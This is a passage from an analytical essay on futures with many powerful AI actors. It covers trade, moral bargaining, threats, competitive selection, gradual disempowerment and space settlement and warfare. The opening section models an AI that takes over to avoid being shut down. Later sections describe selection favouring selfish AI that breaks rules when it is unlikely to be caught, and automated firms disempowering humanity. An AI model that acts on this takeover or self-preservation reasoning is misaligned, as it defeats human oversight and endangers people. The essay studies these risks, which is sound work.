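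Fear of being shut down can be a stronger motive for attack than greed. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that receives a reward of 1 each period and values each period 1 per cent less than the one before. If people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each period, cooperating is worth about 50 to it and taking over is worth 99 minus the cost, so it takes over if the cost is below about 49.

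Saklakov's model leaves out trade, but trade is easy to add. If taking over cost nothing, trade would have to raise the AI's earnings by 97 per cent to keep the peace. If the chance of a shutdown in each period were only 0.1 per cent, a 9 per cent rise would be enough. Legal protection and trade could therefore work much better together than either would alone. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it overstates how attractive an attack would be to the AI systems Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

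The history of human trade gives their proposal some support. They cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, even though neither could have replaced the other's workers with machines.

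The strongest objection to granting these rights is that they could help a moderately powerful AI become an unstoppable one. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI would attack anyway without rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They accept that a later attack could be harder to survive, which is why they would attach duties to the rights. Their reply depends on conflict being almost certain without rights. Someone who expects developers to succeed in aligning AI, or in controlling it by other means, has much less reason to let it accumulate wealth.

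### Trading between different values

Actors can also gain from trade because they disagree about what is good. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges that leave both parties believing that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade*, Paul becomes a vegetarian because Greg cares about animals, and in return Greg gives 1 per cent of his income to fight poverty, which Paul cares about.

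The gains from trade could be enormous if there were whole galaxies to divide. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a case in which most people want a pleasant world of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have every other galaxy within reach, which would give both nearly everything they wanted.

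Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. A gets 95 of a possible 100 points from its home galaxy, and the other 999 together add 5. B gets 0.1 points from each galaxy, however many it already has.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning everything in a war | 50 | 50 |
| 500 galaxies each, with A keeping its home | 97.5 | 50 |
| A keeps its home and B gets the rest | 95 | 99.9 |

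Compared with an equal split, the last division lowers A's total by 2.5 points and almost doubles B's. The Nash bargaining solution also gives A only its home galaxy, even if A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys nothing.

This is also the most hopeful case for a weak actor. If A were far weaker than B, B would gain only 0.1 points by taking A's last galaxy, so even a small loss could deter B. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are this easy to satisfy. They also point out that timing matters, because someone who would be content with a modest share today might become so rich that only their unlimited wants remained unmet, and would then be much harder to satisfy.

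If both actors always want more, and neither values what the other would build, dividing the galaxies equally gives each 50 points out of 100, the same as an even chance of winning them all. The only gain from dividing them is avoiding war. Both actors could do better by building one kind of society that served them both. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom, who might together create beings with plenty of both. If such a society gave each side 80 per cent of what it wanted from every galaxy, each would get 80 points instead of 50.

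Powers with similar values can have less to trade than powers with different ones. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares about nature. Powers with directly opposed values have even less to trade. If one wants to fill every galaxy with life and the other wants to keep them all lifeless, whatever one gains, the other loses, and their only reason to settle is to avoid what they would lose by fighting.

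### How threats could spoil the bargain

The ability to bargain also gives actors a reason to make threats. Suppose B could fill a galaxy with something that A finds horrifying, which would lower A's total by 50 points and B's by only 0.1. B could threaten to do this unless A gave up part of its home. If A refused and B carried out the threat in two galaxies, or 0.2 per cent of the galaxies, A's total would fall from 95 to minus 5, making the future worse than nothing from A's point of view.

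Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats can do great harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. The danger is greatest for anyone who thinks bad things matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to create.

Moorhouse and MacAskill still think trade between people with different values is the most likely route to a near-best future. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because of the arguments about trade. Both think preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires considerable sacrifices. But they doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or that such a system would last.

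## What would long competition do to the competitors?

Several powers could stay at peace for centuries and still change beyond recognition, because each has to keep up with the others. Suppose two friendly countries compete for business, and one lets AI run its companies without waiting for human approval. The other may have to do the same or fall behind, even if people in both countries preferred to require that approval. If this happens enough times, the remaining powers might keep only what helps them compete.

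### What selection would act on

Natural selection happens wherever things vary, get copied, and differ in how widely they spread. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems meet all of these conditions. They vary because companies give them different goals and rules, and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones. Some designs do better because they have fewer ethical constraints. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and it gains when it uses them, though it may do so rarely. AIs could also evolve much faster than humans, since several AI generations might pass in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

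Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that expand their own influence at people's expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AI which happens to be harder to understand, and so harder to control.

Bostrom had made a broader version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People may enjoy music, humour and play partly because these helped our ancestors show off their abilities to mates and allies. Minds that could prove their abilities directly would gain nothing from such displays, and those that skipped them would have more time to work and multiply. Bostrom also imagined minds breaking up into specialised modules that trade with one another. The result could be an enormously productive society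 in which nobody is conscious. He thought only a singleton could prevent this kind of evolution, by setting rules for every competitor.

It is hard to fault the argument that competitors will grow faster if they give up whatever uses resources without helping growth. What will help growth is much less clear, because that depends on laws and customers. Suppose a system can earn an extra 2 by breaking a rule, and the fine is 10. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, it gains 1 on average. With a 30 per cent chance, it loses 1 on average, so an unscrupulous system that understands the odds will obey the rule, just as an honest one would.

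As long as people choose which systems to copy, AI development is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs gentle, but also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked how they looked. Buyers of AI may likewise get the qualities they notice, which need not be the ones that matter most. Hendrycks thinks people will gradually lose even this choice as competition leads companies to remove human checks to save money.

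### An economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed study of the consequences of this kind of competition. Hanson assumed that engineers learn to emulate human brains before they can build other AI of similar ability. These emulations, or "ems", think and feel much as the original people did, but anyone with the hardware can copy them.

Cheap copying would drive wages down to the cost of running a mind. Suppose a copied accountant costs $1 an hour to run, including hardware, energy and cooling, and accountants earn $40 an hour. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit of $39 an hour, so people keep adding copies until the wage is close to $1. A human accountant who needs $10 an hour to live can no longer find work.

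Competition would then reduce leisure. If an em costs $1 an hour to run, one that works 12 hours a day has to earn $2 per working hour to cover the full 24. One that works 16 hours needs only $1.50, so employers prefer it. Hanson also described "spurs", copies that an em makes for one short task and that end or retire to a slower speed afterward. An em could rest for one night, make fifty copies of itself in the morning and have each do a day's work, so fifty days of work would require only one night's rest.

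In Hanson's picture, most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen for being exceptionally productive. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Humans live on their investments. Ems are poor, but they don't go hungry, because a comfortable virtual home costs very little. Many enjoy their work, since employers copy the people who do.

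More of human life survives in this future than in Bostrom's, because ems begin as people and the period is short, perhaps only a year or two in human time. Hanson's premise now looks unlikely, since the AI systems of 2026 were made by training on data and nobody can yet copy a human brain. His reasoning about wages applies to any mind that is cheap to copy, but it fails if a government or a group of ems can limit copying. With several powers, each would have to trust the others to keep to the limit.

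### Failure with no single culprit

Hanson's ems know what is happening to them and mostly accept it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how competition could kill everyone without any person or machine deciding that it should. The main story follows a "production web":

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers. Managers find that it can do almost all of their own work.
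2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.
3. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. One of them extends the software to engineering, including improvements to the management software itself.
4. Robots and software replace the remaining workers, who retire on generous terms. Goods become very cheap. The companies adopt digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing.
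5. People realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival. By then everyone depends on the companies for basic needs, and nobody can stop them.
6. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes which actors do what, but the story ends the same way because competitive pressure drives every version. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

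Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will hurry to rejoin the others. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to stay behind. Similarly, making one company's AI safe may achieve little if its rivals continue as before. Critch recommends reducing the pressure to compete and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside.

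The weakest part of the story is the move from cheap goods to a world without drinkable water. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully and still make sure they had water. In the story, the companies' real goals come from training on productive business practices, so their AI is already somewhat misaligned. Owners could also lose control gradually. Each board might tell its AI to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down, while wishing other boards wouldn't. If each unchecked decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted, and the errors compounded, 10,000 decisions would preserve only 37 per cent. But errors don't always compound, and an AI that served its owners well might warn them or help them reach an agreement with other companies.

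*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, extends the argument from companies to culture and government. Companies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better, people lose influence over them even if no AI tries to seize power. These losses can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying, and a state funded by taxes from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

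### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, but leave out negative feedback, such as people noticing the harm and organising against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the nineteenth-century workers were.

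Jedlička expects this resistance to meet opposition. People whose income depended on AI companies might form a bloc to defend them, and people who had lost work or independence might form another against them. The conflict could begin well before AI was able to run society, because people act on what they expect. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

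Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that every society would lose control in the same way or at the same speed, as a "global and permanent" disempowerment would require.

This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, but a weaker reason to be confident of avoiding it, because the machine-breakers lost. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, so resistance would probably achieve most before AI could replace the people resisting. Differences between countries might not help either if the countries compete, because selection has more effect when competitors vary more. In Critch's scenario, for example,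 stricter countries lose ground to looser ones.

### Copying the winning strategy

Competition might leave human values intact even if humans did none of the work. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between whether human values survive and whether humans do the competing. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't do the guarding, but the guard protects the children because the parent loves them. Likewise, AI could compete on behalf of people who would lose if they competed themselves.

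According to *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), this would require that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources has a strategy that gains them about as much. The assumption's name comes from a proof that, in certain games, the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could use it instead. Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. If the humans form 99 equal groups and each copies the AI, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99 per cent of the influence. The AI might want resources to make paperclips and the humans to make happy lives, but they would gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they used them at the end.

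Christiano offers this as an assumption to use in other arguments and doesn't claim that it is always true. It can fail for a group in several ways:

- The group's AI is less capable than its rivals' because aligning it took time or limited what it could do.
- The group refuses to lie, exploit others or cause suffering, and its rivals don't.
- The group has something fragile to protect, such as human bodies that need food and clean air.
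- The group spends time reflecting on its values or keeping them from drifting, while its rivals simply grow.
- Its rivals' values are easier to spread by persuasion.
- Its members care little about the distant future, or hand their resources to an AI with other goals.
- A rival values growth for its own sake and will burn resources that everyone else wants to save.

Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the post, argued that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes. Users might reject a subtle strategy because they don't understand it, while an unaligned AI could use it freely. Christiano replied that users could give much broader instructions, such as to gain influence that the users could later use however they liked. This helps if users can trust the AI to follow such an instruction, but that requires solving much of the alignment problem first.

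### How much does a small handicap cost?

Suppose two populations start at the same size. One puts all its resources into growth. The other diverts enough to art, rest or the care of humans to lower its growth rate by 1 per cent, so it doubles 99 times while its rival doubles 100 times. After the faster population has doubled n times, it is 2^(0.01n) times as large as the slower one. The table shows the slower population's share of the total for this reduction in growth rate and for two larger ones.

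| Doublings of the faster population | Growth rate 1% lower | 10% lower | 50% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 48% | 33% | 3% |
| 44 | 42% | 4.5% | Almost none |
| 100 | 33% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Almost none | Almost none |

A 1 per cent handicap is ruinous over 1,000 doublings, but the solar system has room for far fewer. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so energy use can double only about 44 times before it reaches the sun's entire output. By then the slower population's share has fallen from 50 to 42 per cent. If growth stops there and neither side can take what the other has, the share stays at 42 per cent. If they can still seize resources from each other, the side that puts more into fighting may keep gaining.

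Larger handicaps matter much sooner, and the early ones may be large. If requiring human approval for every major decision halves a country's growth rate, its share falls to 3 per cent after ten doublings, which would take less than a year in Hanson's economy. Keeping people alive also takes a large share of the available energy at first. Giving ten billion people 10 kilowatts each, roughly what an American uses now, would take five times the world's present energy supply, but less than a trillionth of the sun's output. Competition therefore endangers humans most early on, when supporting them uses so much energy and waiting for their approval slows growth.

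A patient population could avoid the handicap by putting everything into growth at first and spending on what it values once growth stops. It would have to be sure that it would still want those things after 44 doublings. Software can check its copies for errors far better than living cells can, so accidental changes could be very rare. Deliberate changes would be harder to rule out, because each generation might redesign the next to compete better.

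An agreement could also remove the loss. If both populations divert the same 1 per cent, each keeps half of the total however long they grow.

### Could competition produce good values?

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed the assumption, shared by all of these arguments, that human values are a disadvantage in competition. He argued that human values came from fierce competition, so competition can't always destroy them. A group whose members help one another can defeat the same number of isolated individuals. Affection makes people helpful, anger makes them punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to discover useful things. Moral ideas such as justice and honour extend cooperation to whole societies.

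Competition also doesn't have to make everyone alike. Plankton have competed for sunlight for billions of years, and there are still many kinds. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which limits its success. Similarly, if one type of AI became dominant, its rivals would have good reason to specialise in beating it or to unite against it.

Millidge's argument depends on conditions that AI might not meet. Cooperation evolves most easily among parties of roughly equal power who can gain from one another, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. AI systems have good memories, and they might communicate and monitor one another far better than people can. But some could be far more powerful than others. They might also be able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, in which case they would have no use for a general rule against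 it. Some AI systems might merge instead of cooperating. Millidge notes that coordination problems have limited the size of empires, because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes. An AI ruler that could send out copies of itself would have fewer such problems, so competition might end with a few huge minds or a singleton.

Even if AI systems evolved kindness, it might not extend to people. Human cooperation evolved mainly among people who could help or harm one another, and humans still keep billions of animals in factory farms. The argument is a better reason to expect something like friendship within AI societies than to expect humans to benefit from it.

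Carlsmith is similarly unsure how bad a world of unlimited competition would be. He calls actors that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible "locusts". They would still need science and great intelligence, and their world could be endlessly varied. They might also be conscious, if any mind that can model itself is conscious, though nobody knows whether that is true. But Carlsmith thinks their world could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

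### Rivals who don't want a truce

Some contests make every participant worse off. Hanson's ems might all prefer a shorter working day, and two countries might both prefer smaller armies. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help actors agree to stop many such contests, because everyone gains from stopping. Locusts are harder to deal with because they lose nothing they value by competing, and an agreement to slow down would give them less of the only thing they want. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or at least to keep locusts from becoming powerful.

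Constraining competition could require a frightening amount of control. Somebody would have to decide which values were too dangerous and watch for anyone who might be creating an actor that held them. The same authority could support a tyranny or stop people from experimenting and learning. Carlsmith acknowledges that constraint would be risky but still leans toward it.

How much control is necessary depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose powers with 95 per cent of the world's resources agree to divert some of their growth to other things, and a locust with the remaining 5 per cent refuses. If the agreement slows its members by 1 per cent, the locust needs about 425 doublings to catch up, nearly ten times as many as the sun's energy allows. The members could leave it alone, as long as they could defend themselves. If the agreement slows them by 10 per cent, the locust catches up after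 about 42 doublings, and they would have to restrain it before then.

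## Would distance in space keep several civilisations apart and at peace?

Settlers in distant galaxies would be so far away that they would be hard to attack or govern. But long before anyone got that far, the actors on Earth would have to divide up the solar system, where distances are short and nearly all the energy comes from one star.

### The first to use the Sun

William MacAskill warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use the Sun's energy to outgrow everyone else for good, without a war. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so even one part in 100,000 of its output would be about 20,000 times what Earth receives.

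In the growth model for countries on Earth, a rival could catch up once the leader hit a limit. That is harder in space, because everyone draws on the same Sun and the leader can keep whatever it takes first. Suppose the leader and a rival each double their solar collectors every six months, but the rival starts a year later. The leader always has four times as many collectors, so it gets 80 per cent of the energy when the collectors surround the Sun. If the rival starts five years later, the leader gets 99.9 per cent.

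Rivals could try to stop a country from building a swarm of solar collectors in space. The country would have to launch the first collectors from Earth, where others could shoot them down, and a few large, thin mirrors would be easy targets. A big swarm might be much harder to stop. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are already shifting the balance in orbit towards defence. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a country might build slowly and secretly, using equipment it already had in space, until its swarm was too large to challenge. But it also says that an actor with far more intelligent AI on Earth might defeat the swarm's owner. The danger that one actor overpowers the rest is therefore greatest if it leads in both AI and space industry.

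Governments could agree on limits first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops countries from claiming territory in space, but MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources it forbids, and that the United States is very permissive about them. He suggests rules that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or if the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such rules easily, since most think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely. They would have to settle the details in advance, though, because a space economy that doubled every six months would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's present economy to 100 per cent in a little over three years.

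### Dividing up the rest

The Space Governance Plan, which the AI Futures Project published alongside *AI 2040*, would give people shares in the resources of space that they could sell after a waiting period. It also considers distributing the resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. Part of the reasoning is that if actors expected to get whatever they could bargain for, they would spend the intelligence explosion trying to strengthen their bargaining positions instead of cooperating to reduce its risks.

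*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to letting people sell their shares of space. When Russia privatised its state companies, it gave vouchers to ordinary people, who mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. The stakes would be higher in space, because energy could extend life, and the owner of a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The critique proposes either banning such sales or allocating only the resources within 1,000 light-years now and deciding on the rest later. The second option would leave nearly all of space unallocated, since our galaxy alone is about 100,000 light-years across.

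A commenter pointed out that people could claim extra shares by copying themselves. The critique's author replied that the rules could count all of a person's copies as one owner. But the example of the household assistant with seventeen copies showed that it can be hard to tell whether copies are one actor or several, and after a few thousand years a person's copies might have little in common.

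### How fast could settlers spread?

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that a civilisation could start settling the reachable universe within decades. It would take Mercury apart and build solar collectors from the material, using the energy from each batch to build the next. About six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every reachable galaxy, and each probe would build copies of itself on arrival. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* argues that such machines are feasible and describes how to make one, including its computer circuits, from asteroid material.

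Faster probes can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant ones out of range. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach roughly 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and 4 billion at 99 per cent of it.

Rival settlers would also want speed to arrive first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson argued that the settlers at the frontier would increasingly be those who had put the most resources into reaching the next star quickly, even if they used up most of what they found. The table shows how many resources the final increase in speed takes.

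| Probe's speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram, compared with half light speed | Years to reach Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5,000,000 |
| 90% | 8 | 2,778,000 |
| 99% | 39 | 2,525,000 |
| 99.9% | 138 | 2,503,000 |

Raising a probe's speed from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes more than three times the energy and shortens the journey by less than 1 per cent. But over 2.5 million light years, the faster probe arrives about 23,000 years earlier, which is enough to win a galaxy if the first to arrive keeps it. If every rival does the same, they all use more energy and none gains an advantage.

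It is unclear how much such a race would waste. Six hours of sunlight is trivial for a star that will shine for billions of years. The loss would be serious only if racers could use up a star's energy far faster than the star releases it, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) leaves open whether that is feasible. In the worst case, the race could consume much of what makes settlement worthwhile and favour the "locusts" that want only to expand.

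### War between galaxies

Once settlers had filled a galaxy, their neighbours might try to take it from them. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that can use all of its energy and has every technology that known physics allows. Millidge considers lasers, very fast projectiles and invasion fleets, and concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a prepared defender.

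**Lasers.** An attacker could combine the power of many stars into a beam of 10³⁵ watts. Blowing Earth apart would take a little over 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in about two milliseconds. Millidge's figure of ten microseconds is too short. Either way, the defender would get no warning, because the beam travels as fast as the light that would reveal it.

Focusing the beam is harder than Millidge suggests. Light spreads out as it travels, and the width of the mirror needed is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the target. For light with a wavelength of one micron and a target as wide as Earth, the mirror would have to be nearly 2 million kilometres across, about five times the distance from Earth to the Moon. Millidge mentions mirrors thousands of kilometres across. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics critique, points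 out this error but overestimates the mirror needed, giving a width of at least 10¹⁴ metres for a target a few hundred kilometres wide, when about 10¹¹ would be enough. A 5,000-kilometre mirror could still destroy Earth in about five minutes, even though less than a hundred-thousandth of the beam would hit it.

The defender's main protection is that the attacker's information is old. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit after 5 million years. But a space habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, would end up about 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it, more than a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

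A cautious civilisation would therefore take hydrogen out of its stars and live in billions of habitats that changed course at random. Millidge compares attacking it to "trying to punch holes in a fog". Spreading out would make the civilisation safer, but minds spread across such distances think more slowly than minds packed close together. It would also have to scatter before any attack came. Millidge's idea of hiding behind a black hole is less promising because, as the critique points out, a black hole's gravity can focus light behind it.

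**Projectiles.** An attacker could also launch objects at close to the speed of light. These can carry sensors and steer towards moving habitats, but they arrive after the light from their launch. At 90 per cent of light speed, a projectile takes about 2.78 million years to cross the gap, so a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare. If the first light the defender sees left the projectile when it was 100 light-years away, the warning is only 11 years. If the projectile was one light-hour away, the warning is under seven minutes. Early detection is therefore crucial. Attackers could keep their projectiles cold and dark, while defenders could place sensors far outside their galaxy and spread dust along the likely routes.

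Instead of destroying a projectile, the defender can use lasers to blind its sensors, damage its thrusters and push it slightly off course. The projectile will then probably fly through the galaxy without hitting anything. According to the critique, even this small push takes a lot of energy, an estimated 10²⁰ joules to deflect a billion-kilogram projectile by 25 metres per second. But the attacker would have used about 10²⁶ joules to accelerate it to 90 per cent of light speed, about a million times as much as the defender.

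**Invasion fleets.** An invader has to slow down when it arrives. If its engines expel exhaust at a tenth of light speed, stopping from half light speed takes about 240 tonnes of fuel for every tonne delivered, and stopping from 90 per cent takes about 2.5 million tonnes. The critique notes that a magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel. But both methods give off light or heat that the defender could detect, perhaps for thousands of years. The surviving invaders would then be millions of light-years from their own industry, facing an opponent with all of its industry nearby. Millidge thinks an invasion would make sense only after a long bombardment.

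If this is right, an attacker would lose more than it gained by taking a settled galaxy. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. Wiblin infers in *War in space* that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a settlement period of a few million years could fix the division of the universe for billions of years. Millidge allows for two exceptions. An attacker might hate its neighbour enough to accept the loss, or might reach a young civilisation while it still kept everything around its stars.

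### Where the case for defence is weakest

Millidge considers two civilisations of about equal strength. Even if defence had a hundredfold advantage, an attacker with a thousand galaxies could overwhelm a defender with one similar galaxy, though the attacker's more distant galaxies would take much longer to join the attack. The attack might not be worthwhile, since it could use up the equivalent of a hundred galaxies' resources to gain one, but the attacker might go ahead anyway if it feared its neighbour.

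Hidden self-replicating probes could reduce the resources an attacker needs. A one-tonne probe that landed unnoticed and doubled its mass every year would have about half the mass of our asteroid belt after 60 years. It could then build lasers inside the defender's galaxy. If an attacker sent a billion such probes and the defender stopped 99.9999 per cent of them, a thousand would get through. Millidge expects the defender to monitor every large movement of mass or energy in its galaxy, and this monitoring would have to continue for millions of years, even under bombardment.

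New physics could overturn the whole analysis. Millidge assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that there are no wormholes, which could let an army cross the distance almost instantly. These assumptions are reasonable, but the civilisations would have had millions of years to look for exceptions.

The most practical objection is that most neighbours would be much closer together. The table compares an attack from the nearest star with one from Andromeda.

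| | Nearest star (4.2 light-years) | Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when a laser arrives | 8.4 years | 5 million years |
| How far a habitat moves off its expected path after a change of 1 metre per second | 270,000 km | 160 billion km |
| Mirror needed for a spot as wide as Earth | 3 km | 1.9 million km |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 170 days | 280,000 years |

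Millidge thinks defence keeps a small advantage between neighbouring stars, but the numbers make this much less certain. According to *Colder war*, a first strike was so tempting early in the Cold War because an attacker could hit everything at once, each hit was devastating, and the victim could neither block the attack nor see it coming in time. Lasers fired from a nearby star would meet all these conditions against planets and other fixed targets. Habitats that moved unpredictably and could strike back would make a first strike less attractive, so young colonies would be in the most danger before they had built any.

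### Neighbours that nobody can police

Some writers expect expansion into space to bring more conflict. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would increase the risk of catastrophe, partly because technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. He recommends against building colonies. In a 2018 paper on space colonisation and suffering, Torres argues that colonists would come to differ in their bodies, cultures and values, that they would have reasons to fear one another, and that no central authority could reach them in time to keep the peace.

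These arguments can be right about nearby colonies even if Millidge is right about galaxies. Deudney's asteroids are a danger within the solar system, where they could arrive in months or years. Torres's argument is strongest for civilisations at neighbouring stars, which are close enough to threaten each other but too far apart to negotiate during a crisis. Each side would also have only old information about the other's weapons. Civilisations in different galaxies would have even less chance to negotiate, but also less to fear from an attack.

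If civilisations were safe from conquest, nobody could stop one from doing terrible things at home. Forethought highlights three dangers: a wasteful race to expand, the deliberate creation of suffering on an enormous scale, and experiments that could destroy everyone else. Such an experiment might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a fully advanced civilisation could trigger it on purpose. If it is possible, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it happening in each of a billion independent galaxies would mean a 63 per cent chance that it happens in at least one.

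Punishment afterwards would be useless against vacuum decay and very slow against anything else. Empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, but a message from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years. Forethought therefore develops an idea from the AI Futures Project's plan. Every probe would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that remained stronger than anyone in the new colony. It would enforce a short list of rules and stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself, but otherwise let the colonists govern themselves. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies, since a trading partner in Andromeda could otherwise cheat for more than two million years before anyone on Earth found out.

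Together, these nightwatchmen would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though they had no capital and the colonies ran most of their own affairs. They could make a world of many societies last, but they would also have the main risks of rule by one power. A bad rule might be impossible to change, and a flaw shared by every copy could affect every colony at once. Different designs would protect against a shared flaw but make it more likely that at least one would fail. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without a strong guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules. The nightwatchmen would also have to leave with the first capable probes, because any sent later might never catch up.

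### When would expanding civilisations meet?

Nightwatchmen from Earth could not control civilisations that began elsewhere. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate when humanity's descendants might meet some. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents other grabby civilisations from starting there and lasts until another displaces it. Their model has three parameters:

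- how often grabby civilisations appear
- how fast they expand
- how strongly the chance of one appearing rises with time

The last of these comes from the idea that life must pass through several very unlikely steps, such as the first living cell, before it can build a civilisation. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Hanson and colleagues estimate n partly from Earth's history. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies about 12 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left here, which implies about 4. After considering other evidence, they use 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

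With so many steps, most civilisations should appear much later than ours, around stars that will outlive the Sun by trillions of years. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that starts in empty space must start early. Assuming our date is typical of when grabby civilisations begin, they can estimate how often one appears.

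Hanson and colleagues use the absence of visible aliens to estimate how fast grabby civilisations expand. If a civilisation a billion light-years away started expanding at half the speed of light, people here could see it for about a billion years before it arrived. At 90 per cent of light speed, they would have only about 110 million years, so most observers would see nothing. Because we see nothing, Hanson and colleagues conclude that these civilisations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

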